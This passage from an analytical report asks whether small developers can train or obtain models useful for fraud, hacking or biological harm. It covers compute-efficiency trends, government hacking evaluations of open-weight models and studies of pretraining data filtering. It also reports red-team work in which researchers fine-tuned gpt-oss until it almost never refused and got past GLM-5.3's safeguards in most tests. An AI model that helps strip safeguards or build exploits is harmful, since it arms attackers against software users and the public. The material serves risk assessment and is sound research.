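Some of the compute figures behind that conclusion are doubtful. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP from the website LifeArchitect.ai. This is about forty times 10^26 FLOP, the level that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the largest training runs have likely exceeded. They acknowledge the uncertainty and repeated the analysis without the website's estimates. This left DeepSeek-V3 as the best model, with a score of 73.2%, but they still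 found that compute mattered most.

The 80–90% figure relies on a training compute estimate of 10^25.8 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, which is what the 6 × parameters × tokens rule gives for all 671 billion of its parameters. Counting only the 37 billion active on any one token gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about four times Llama 2 70B's compute instead of seventy times. Better data and methods would then have to explain much more of the improvement. Compute clearly matters at the frontier, but the 80–90% figure is less certain than it looks.

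Below the frontier, Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest training run that reached a modest score of 15%. Among major developers, the compute needed fell 50-fold, from about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 2.5 × 10^21 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. With small developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold. Over the 26 months from January 2023 to the end of the sample, these declines average about 6-fold and 60-fold a year, close to the range of the other estimates.

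The 50-fold fall measures how much compute a developer can save by starting from an existing model, so it is a poor guide to training from scratch. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down its 15-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 and retraining the smaller model with the original as its teacher. Nvidia had trained Nemotron-4 on 8 trillion tokens, which takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than Flan-UL2 used.

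The 8,000-fold figure is weaker still, because Mertens and colleagues mention it as an unreported result and don't name the model behind it. Measured from Flan-UL2, it implies a training run of about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP, or roughly $20 of chip time. A model that cheap may have passed, but a wrong compute figure or leaked test questions could produce the same result. The figure is weak evidence until someone identifies the model and checks it.

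Mertens and colleagues found that small developers, defined by the average compute of their models rather than by budget, were on average the least efficient group. Every major developer got more from its compute, from 2.3 times as much for DeepSeek to 60 times as much for Microsoft. DeepSeek's figure is probably too low because of how the researchers counted its largest model. Microsoft's lead may owe a lot to training its phi models on synthetic textbooks, which may also suit a multiple-choice test.

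Efficiency varies so much that the average small developer can be inefficient even if a few small developers hold the records. Even among models from the same developer, one near the top of the range used compute 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the gap was 186-fold. A small developer therefore can't expect to match the record, though it can benefit if whoever sets the record publishes the model.

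### Gains that grow with scale

Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same factor at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training transformers and the older LSTMs, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, on the same web text. It measured how far each model's loss was above the floor that no model can beat. This excess was proportional to compute to the power −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for transformers. The transformer's excess loss falls faster with compute, so its advantage widens as models improve. LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute as transformers to reach the higher of two loss levels, and 29 times as much to reach the lower one.

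Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. At that scale, the switch to transformers cut the compute needed 352-fold. Following the Chinchilla study's advice to train on more text for a given model size cut it another 3.7-fold. All the other changes they counted, including designs that use only part of the model for each token, together cut it another 2.6-fold. The total reduction since 2012 is about 3,360-fold, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total may be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they credit to better hardware over a decade.

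That leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained in the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's 2024 study found. In an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, the unexplained factor was about three.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of the historical rate came from spending more on methods that already existed. If researchers had invented nothing after the transformer and only trained larger ones each year, efficiency would still have appeared to improve every year when measured against LSTMs. In one of their examples, the same series of models improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs and not at all compared with ordinary transformers. The historical rate of threefold a year from 2012 to 2023 is therefore a weak basis for predicting how fast developers will catch up with models that are already transformers.

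The size of the effect is very uncertain because the extrapolation reaches nearly five powers of ten beyond the largest experimental runs. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives a total gain anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even when the curves must still match the measured results at 10^16 FLOP. The two large changes account for most of the gain in every version. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the bias toward large scales as conclusively shown, but the experiments are too small to establish that. Mertens and colleagues, whose sample starts after both changes, found no statistically significant steepening between 2022 and 2025.

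Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on data, training all their models on one web corpus. They roughly estimated that better data reduces the compute needed by at most threefold, but left this out of their total because it was too uncertain. In the experiment on corpora from 2019 to 2025, the compute needed to reach a given test score fell 12-fold, so the omitted effect could be large.

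Other gains may grow with scale too. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that using only part of a model for each token gives a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two higher estimates, 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP, and in both the gain increases with compute. Forethought also suspects that reinforcement learning works better at scale, which would fit DeepSeek's failed early trials with small models.

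These results are less reassuring about small developers than they first appear. A run of 10^16 FLOP costs about a cent, and small developers with a few million dollars can train well beyond the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain in the thousands. They can also use the transformer and the recommendations in the Chinchilla study for free. Scale-dependent gains put them at a disadvantage mainly when they compete with frontier laboratories.

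*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates progress in low-cost training from scratch by comparing GPT-2 with nanochat, an open project that matched it seven years later on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, while training nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less. The essay roughly divides this drop into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from using the chips better, 5-fold from better training methods and 8-fold from better data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations, by 40-fold together, or about 1.7-fold a year. The corpus experiment, which also used small models and no synthetic data, gave 1.57-fold a year. Scher's 16- to 60-fold a year comes from larger models that could also draw on distillation, synthetic data and training for reasoning, so a small developer without access to a stronger model has little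 reason to expect a similar rate.

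## What can small and open models do in fraud, persuasion and hacking?

Fraud and propaganda take little computing, so someone with a few thousand dollars can produce them using models anyone can download. Hacking takes more. Small models can spot some software flaws, but the open-weight models that can build a working attack come from well-funded companies. A small developer can use those models without paying to train them, but that doesn't mean it could train one itself.

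### Fraud and propaganda on old chips

A scam email or political post is at most a few hundred tokens long, and a model doesn't need to be highly capable to write one. In *Small models, big threats* (2026), Prateek Puri, a researcher at the American institute RAND, estimated how much computing power scam and political influence campaigns would need. He based the scale of each campaign on real cases, then measured the computing power needed to generate the text, speech and images on Nvidia's V100, a data-center chip from 2017.

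| Campaign | Real case | Simulated scale |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent emails to a company's staff | Ubiquiti, which lost over $46 million in 2015 | 2,500–25,000 emails |
| Automated political posts | A network of 13,000 fake accounts posting about Brexit | 50,000–100,000 posts |
| Phone scams with a cloned voice | Scams reported in a McAfee survey | A spoken reply within 1–2 seconds |
| Fake nude images for blackmail | The DeepNude app of 2019 | About 100,000 images |

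The text models had between 2 and 30 billion parameters. Puri raised the upper estimates tenfold to cover work the simulation left out, such as looking up personal details about the victims. Ten V100 GPUs were still enough for any of the campaigns, and they cost a few thousand dollars second-hand.

The text campaigns need far less than that. At 2 operations per parameter for each token, the largest version of the political campaign, with 100,000 posts of 100 tokens from a 30-billion-parameter model, takes

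2 × (30 × 10^9) × (100,000 × 100) = 6 × 10^17 FLOP

At the chip speed and $2 hourly price used earlier, that costs about 80 cents. Even at a tenth of that speed, which allows for the inefficiency of writing one token at a time, it would cost under $10. Voice scams are more demanding because the victim expects an answer within a second or two, so the attacker needs a fast enough chip during the call.

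Puri relies on other people's experiments to assess whether the output would fool or persuade anyone. In a 2025 study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more persuasive on political issues than a human control group, and as persuasive as many larger models. In two other studies, models with under a billion parameters produced fake faces and synthetic speech that people recognized as fake only about 60% of the time.

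The evidence on fraudulent emails is less direct. Claude 3.5, a commercial model, wrote them as persuasively as human experts did. Puri points out that several open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer have since overtaken it in head-to-head votes by users, but those votes reflect which chat answers people prefer, not how well a model deceives.

Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models under 30 billion parameters can carry out these campaigns successfully. The simulation assumes that the email fraudster already controls company accounts, which may be the hardest part of the crime. It also counts only the computing needed to run the models, not the computing that Microsoft, Mistral, Meta and other companies had already used to train them.

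### Smaller is not the same as cheaper to train

Puri also collected test results for more than 5,000 open models and averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks. The number of parameters a model needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year. The best model on the list averaged 52%, so 35% is a modest score. Puri also warns that some developers may have tuned their models to the tests.

The fall makes models cheaper to run, but it doesn't mean that training got ten times cheaper, because developers now train small models on far more text. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that recent ones use about 20 times as much text per parameter as the Chinchilla study recommends. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens, the Qwen2.5 maximum, would take 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly as much as the 8.4 × 10^23 used for Meta's Llama 2, which has ten times as many parameters but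 was trained on 2 trillion tokens. People who download the smaller model save a lot each time they run it because its developer spent so much on training.

Restricting access to compute would be a poor way to stop these campaigns, because legitimate businesses use as much or more. Puri compared the campaigns with five ordinary jobs and reports that every job took more compute than any campaign. This is right for the largest job, training a system to recommend advertisements, which takes 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP, but it seems wrong for the smallest. Puri puts a day of transcription for a 20-seat call center at no more than 10^14 FLOP, while even the smallest simulated political campaign takes about 10^16 by the rule of 2 operations per parameter. Still, a limit low enough to prevent the campaigns would also stop a biology laboratory from predicting the structures of a few hundred proteins.

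### How far open-weight models lag in hacking

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares two open-weight models with closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private and sell access.

One part of the comparison used 70 tasks, such as finding flaws in programs and breaking codes. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, and eight call for an expert with more than ten years in the field. Each model got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. In 2025, AISI had found that open-weight models were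 6 to 10 months behind closed ones.

AISI also tested the models in a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model just under seven months older. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking ability even when it came out.

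AISI gives this second test less weight because it has only a few simulated networks. A model may also stall because it plans badly over a long task, not because it lacks hacking skill. The networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results are only weak evidence of how a model would do against a well-guarded company.

An attempt of 100 million tokens on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. For $1,000, an attacker could make 21 attempts with GLM-5.2 or 840 with V4-Pro. Repeated attempts help if a model fails partly by chance, but not if it lacks a skill that one of the steps requires.

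AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in overall hacking ability. But the gap between GLM-5.2 and the strongest closed models varied greatly between tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because of its skill at building exploits, which are working attacks that take advantage of a flaw.

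| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Doctoral-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Difficult hacking puzzles (CTF Archive) | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Building exploits for a web browser (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 scored nearly the same as Mythos Preview on science questions, but well under half as much on building exploits. Most of the compute savings in the earlier sections were measured on mathematics and science tests, so they are weak evidence about hacking.

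Moonshot's Kimi K3 showed a similar weakness in July. It scored 32.2% overall in a joint preliminary test by AISI and CAISI, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The tests included exploit building (NIST, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*).

Open-weight models improved quickly after that. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. In the company's own tests, only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were better at building exploits, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that the model could build complete exploits on its own, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.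 Anthropic competes with Z.ai and may benefit if customers and governments distrust open-weight models.

But an independent experiment supports the conclusion. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), written for Epoch AI, reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six recent releases of the Firefox browser before the relevant fixes had reached users. Each cost about $1,000 in computing. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, already knew about the flaws, so the experiment tested whether the model could build attacks more than whether it could find new weaknesses.

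Epoch AI also combines several hacking tests into one score. On that score, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier, according to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026). That lag is longer than the four months Epoch AI gives for general ability. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, and the model matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Neither model completed the hardest network.

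| Open-weight model | Test | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 separate tasks (AISI) | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 separate tasks (AISI) | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step network (AISI) | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Combined score (Lee and Barry) | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three newer networks (AISI) | About 5 months, counting from the release of its weights |

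### Attackers can skip the training bill

None of these models came from a small developer. According to CAISI, Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, and its shares were worth about $65 billion in July 2026. Moonshot and DeepSeek are also far too large to count as small. The test results therefore measure what an attacker can get without any training compute.

Running the models still takes powerful hardware. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on recent Nvidia data-center chips, which few individuals own. But anyone can rent such chips or pay a hosting company by the token, and AISI's $46 run was priced that way. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, small developers could keep using the current models indefinitely but wouldn't get later ones.

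A developer that publishes weights also gives up most of its control over misuse. It can't watch for suspicious requests or ban a user, and people with the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse. Even without changing the weights, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of their simulated tests. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, but it never refused in ten exploit-building tasks with no openly malicious purpose.

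There is less public evidence about real attacks. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent's software can be open-source while the model behind it is closed, so the attackers may have used either kind of model. In October, a wave of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities led Lambert to publish *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He thinks this was when AI's cyber risks began to materialize, but he cautions that cryptocurrency thefts are poor evidence of new harm because that industry has a long history of them.

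### Small models can spot a flaw they are shown

If small models were good enough for hacking, the models of billion-dollar companies would matter less. Stanislav Fort argued something close to this in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* in April 2026. Fort is chief scientist of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws. AISLE competes with Mythos, and it benefits if customers believe that a well-designed system matters more than the model inside it.

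Fort tested eight models on a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had showcased as a discovery by Mythos Preview. He isolated the code containing the flaw, explained what the code did, and asked the models to assess its security. All eight spotted the flaw, including the smallest, which used 3.6 billion parameters per token and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

The models' results differed on a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. Only one model explained the flaw fully, a second explained part of it, and a third declared the code safe. The successful model used just 5.1 billion parameters per token, so size did not decide the result. Qwen3 32B did well on the first flaw and worst on the second. Fort calls this ability "jagged", meaning a model's rank on one security task is a poor predictor of its rank on another.

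After a reader reported a false alarm, Fort ran seven models on the repaired FreeBSD code. Six of them claimed at least once that the safe code was still vulnerable, and 13 of the 19 runs ended in a false alarm. A model that calls all suspicious code vulnerable will find every real flaw, but its answers are of little use. The main part of FreeBSD has about 35,000 files, so a scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of them would raise 350 false alarms.

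Critics replied that Fort had skipped the hard parts: searching a whole codebase and building an attack. Mythos had received only a general instruction to look for vulnerabilities, without being shown the relevant lines. Semgrep, another company that sells code-scanning software, tested models under conditions closer to those of the Mythos test. Its researchers gave the models tools, directed them to the files with the two flaws, and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw, not even Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, two of the strongest models generally available at the time. Telling the models exactly which function to examine helped only a little.

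Fort didn't test whether the models could build attacks either. They described how an attack might work, but nobody tried it. He says the experiments don't show open models discovering and exploiting the flaw by themselves, and he accepts that building exploits may depend more on frontier models.

### Searching everything with a cheap model

AISLE answered the first criticism with a simple program that gives every file in a codebase to a cheap model, then has the model review its own findings. In *System Over Model*, Fort first tried it on the file with the FreeBSD flaw, without indicating where in the 1,653 lines to look. Across six models, 13 of 18 runs found the flaw. After the flaw was repaired, only one of 18 runs wrongly reported it. The reviewing stage removed most false alarms but also made the program miss some real flaws.

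Fort then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, with OpenAI's smallest commercial model. The scan took ten hours and left hundreds of candidate bugs. AISLE's staff used coding assistants to examine the 30 to 40 most promising, and several turned out to be real bugs that nobody had reported. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one of them. Another appeared to be 26 years old, though FreeBSD's security team had not yet decided how serious it was. All the experiments and scans together cost less than $100 in model fees, not counting the reviewers' time.

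This is good evidence that cheap models can help search a large codebase. It also partly explains Semgrep's failures, since GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs with AISLE's program. That program includes instructions AISLE wrote for common types of mistakes, which supply some of the expertise that Mythos has in its parameters. AISLE has published the program, so others can use that expertise for free.

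Fort admits several of the method's limits. The program reliably detected only a handful of the 15 flaws that AISLE had earlier found in the encryption software OpenSSL, and all the models missed some. He claims no success with the subtler OpenBSD flaw. AISLE's commercial system has a stronger record, which includes finding six flaws in the widely used program cURL after Mythos had scanned it. But the system uses a range of models, some of them large, so its record isn't evidence about small ones.

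An attacker may tolerate more false alarms than a defender because an attacker needs only one usable flaw. The attacker still has to work out which reported flaw is real and turn it into an attack. In April, that required either an expert or a model like Mythos. Since August, attackers have also been able to use GLM-5.3, which is open-weight but not small.

The "small" models in these tests are not examples of small-scale training either, since OpenAI, Alibaba, Google and Mistral trained most of them.

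### Training a small model on security data

A small developer could instead take a general model and train it further on carefully chosen security material. IBM did this with open-weight models from Alibaba and OpenAI to make CyberPal 2.0, a family of four models for companies that defend their own networks. The models have 4 to 20 billion parameters (Levi, Ohayon and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*).

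The training data was based on an earlier IBM collection of about 403,000 questions and answers, built from public catalogs of software flaws, attack patterns and detection rules. Security experts worked with a model to outline the steps a good answer should follow for each of 105 kinds of task. A 120-billion-parameter open model from OpenAI then searched for supporting documents and rewrote the short answers as longer explanations.

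The new models beat the ordinary versions of the same models by 7 to 14 percentage points, averaged over nine security benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 65.9% to 80.4%. The model that had rewritten its training data scored 74.2%, so the smaller model did more than reproduce that model's knowledge.

Levi and colleagues tested which part of the work mattered by training the 4-billion-parameter model on several versions of the data.

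| Training data for the 4-billion-parameter model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None added (Alibaba's own post-trained version) | 65.2% |
| Original question collection | 68.6% |
| Rewritten to general-purpose formats | 70.0% |
| Rewritten to the experts' formats, without searches | 71.1% |
| Full method, with a 400-billion-parameter rewriter | 72.3% |
| Full method, with the 120-billion-parameter rewriter | 72.7% |

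For this kind of task, knowledge of the field helped more than a larger rewriting model. The experts' formats added 2.6 points over general-purpose ones, while a rewriter more than three times larger brought no improvement.

The training was also cheap. The final set probably held around half a million examples, none longer than 8,192 tokens in training. Training the 14-billion-parameter model on them twice would therefore take at most about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, or $1,300 at October's chip price. Producing the data was an additional expense and required security experts, who may be harder for a small developer to find than the money.

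But these gains are in answering questions about security, not in hacking. The 4-billion-parameter model's largest gain, from 50.0% to 81.2%, was in matching a reported flaw to the correct entry in a standard list of weaknesses. It gained only one point on practice questions for a professional security exam. The models also improved on two more practical tests, which asked them to identify the technique described in a report on an attack and to adjust a flaw's severity rating for a particular product. Neither test requires a model to act in a network, see what happens and try something else.

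None of the nine benchmarks measures such agent work either. IBM deliberately avoided training CyberPal to attack, so its results can't show whether similar data would produce a capable attacker. They also give little reason to assume it would, since GLM-5.2 nearly matched Mythos Preview on science questions but fell far behind at building exploits. Cisco's Antares models, which look for vulnerabilities in code, are closer to practical security work, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But cheap general models could already find vulnerabilities to some extent.

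The best evidence that further training can produce an agent able to hack comes from Z.ai. The company says that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). If so, Z.ai turned a model that was weak at building exploits into one that was good at it without new pretraining. GLM-5.2's weights are public, so other developers could start from the same place. But they would also need practice tasks, engineers and the compute to run the model's attempts at those tasks, which could cost far more than a small developer can afford.

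Z.ai presented the hacking ability as a by-product of better programming, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview. If they are right, a small developer would find it hard to add the ability with security texts alone, because the model would first have to be very good at programming. The ability would also be hard to remove by choosing data. Moonshot says it cut hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), but the model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's three new networks.

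## Can a small developer build dangerous biological or chemical capability?

A small developer can download a general-purpose model that matches specialists on some written biology tests, and could afford to train a leading model of proteins or DNA from scratch. Neither would give it a weapon, because someone would still have to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and test the result, whereas a hacking model can try an attack on a computer and get the result at once. In the largest public trial so far, novices with the best models of mid-2025 completed laboratory work no more often than novices with a search engine, but newer models make fewer of the mistakes that held those novices back.

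General-purpose models could help mainly people without much training, by explaining the science and troubleshooting experiments. Specialized models learn from protein sequences, DNA or molecules instead of ordinary text. They predict properties and propose designs, which mostly helps people who already know the field.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a seven-figure computing budget, who could do a lot of extra post-training but couldn't train such a model from scratch. Apart from the skills, this attacker is close to the richest small developer considered in this report.

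The team trained the larger version of gpt-oss, which has about 120 billion parameters, until it almost never refused a harmful request. They also used reinforcement learning to train it on specialist tasks, giving it access to a web browser. Some of the tasks targeted its weakest skill, finding errors in laboratory protocols.

OpenAI compared the specially trained gpt-oss with o3, a leading closed model of the time. It had rated o3 below its "High" level for biology, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the specially trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and scored lower on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. On four more tests, run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with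 a browser. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would add little to what other open models already offered.

The specialist training substantially raised scores on many of the tests, partly because the model had stopped refusing. But even with OpenAI's best training methods and carefully chosen data, gpt-oss only reached about the level of a stronger general model. Better specialist data seems to improve a fixed base model by a limited amount. These results come from one company testing a product it wanted to release, and another team might have got further. All eight tests were about biology, so they provide little evidence about chemistry.

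A rating below High also did not imply a wide safety margin. OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

### Newer base models

OpenAI's result applies to a base model from 2025, and a developer can now start with a better one. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 has about the same overall ability as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, according to CAISI. The nonprofit SaferAI found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, The Next Web reports. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks, which had both peaceful and harmful uses. A small developer could therefore probably download a more capable model than OpenAI's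 specially trained gpt-oss, without paying for specialist training.

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are newer still, but the tests described in the previous section covered their hacking ability, not biology.

An open model built for something else can do well on biology questions. Meta designed its 32-billion-parameter Code World Model for programming. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that it was roughly on par with human experts on a test of virology troubleshooting and another on human pathogens, though it scored no higher than other open models.

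Matching the experts on the virology test is less alarming than it sounds, because a model can do it while getting most of the questions wrong. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own fields, compared with 43.8% for the best model when the test came out.

The best closed models may no longer be widening their lead on such tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found OpenAI's November model highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump. A slowdown would make it easier for open models to catch up, but the tests may instead have become too easy to separate the best models.

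### Removing the knowledge from the training data

If a model loses an ability when its developer removes the relevant text from the training data, compute alone can't have produced that ability. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. Training one model takes about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or $32,000 of chip time at $2 per chip-hour.

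One model trained on unfiltered text. For the others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list linked to hazardous biology. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of those in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A looser version used a trained classifier to keep flagged documents it judged harmless in the final stage, and removed only 4.96% there. All the models trained on the same number of tokens. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

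The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice biology questions, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Some answers were easy to guess, and always picking the longest of the four options scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others.

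On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no measurable loss of general knowledge or common sense. Since all the models had the same design and used the same compute, the difference must have come from the training text.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on the missing subject. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid the safeguards added after pretraining.

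But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the text used in the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the filtering would take less than $100 of computing for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to get. The harmless material they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, including the accompanying tests, and hazardous material could require rarer expertise. On these estimates, a small developer starting from a filtered model would spend far more on data than on compute.

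The filtered models also answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, even though they had never learned that information. Filtering therefore protects less when the information is easy to find and the model has a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool directly, so the model might add little.

The models were small and knew only a modest amount to begin with. The researchers stopped training once the models passed 50% on the standard version of the test. They measured factual knowledge, not the ability to plan or troubleshoot an experiment. The result is therefore strong evidence that a model's factual knowledge depends on its training data, but much weaker evidence about practical skill.

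### Halving the data is different from removing it

OpenAI got a different result with gpt-oss. It filtered hazardous material from the pretraining text and cut several biology datasets roughly in half, but gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability that was trained without that cut. Wallace and colleagues saw no substantial effect from the reduction and suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little by adding the missing biology text back.

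*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares these experiments and concludes that whether filtering works may depend heavily on how a developer does it. Companies seldom publish how much data they removed, so outsiders can't easily tell why one attempt worked and another failed. Removing a whole field of science seems to work better than removing a narrow topic, perhaps because a model can infer some of the missing information from related material.

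The size of the cut probably explains part of the difference. A model must train on a fact hundreds of times to store it efficiently, so halving the repetitions of a common fact may leave enough, while removing nearly all of them does not. OpenAI also compared two different models, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained nearly identical ones, so their experiment is the better test of the data's effect.

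Later work suggests that removing data has a larger effect as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. For the largest models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, this caused a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" on medical text, the reverse of a compute multiplier. A developer who leaves out the relevant data can therefore lose far more effective compute than the general data improvements described earlier would save.

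In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (November 2026) went beyond filtering by training models to be worse at medicine during pretraining. Restoring a 1-billion-parameter model's performance on medical text took more than 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone. Neither follow-up tested a model close to the size of GLM-5.2.

All of this protection depends on the model's publisher. A small developer can choose its own data if it trains a model itself, or download a different model if the first lacks the knowledge the developer wants. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web.

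### Models of proteins, DNA and molecules

Specialized biological models are much cheaper to train than frontier language models. Biologists write a protein's chain of building blocks as a string of letters, so a computer can process it much like text. Developers may train a model to predict hidden letters in these strings. The model can then help estimate how a mutation will affect a protein or which parts of the protein touch when it folds. Researchers use such models to develop medicines and enzymes, but Maiwald and colleagues warn that they could also help someone design new pathogens.

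The usual rule of 6 × parameters × tokens gives a rough estimate of training compute. Training the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models, takes about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. ESM3, a later protein model from EvolutionaryScale, has up to 98 billion parameters and took about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Evo 2, a genome model from a team led by the Arc Institute, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which works out to 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

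| Model or threshold | Training compute | Chip cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 3-billion-parameter version | 2 × 10^22 FLOP | $26,000 |
| US threshold for biological sequence models, 2023 | 10^23 FLOP | $140,000 |
| ESM3, largest version | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | $1.5 million |
| Evo 2, largest version | 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP | $3.1 million |
| EU threshold for general-purpose models | 10^25 FLOP | $14 million |
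| US threshold for general models, 2023 | 10^26 FLOP | $140 million |

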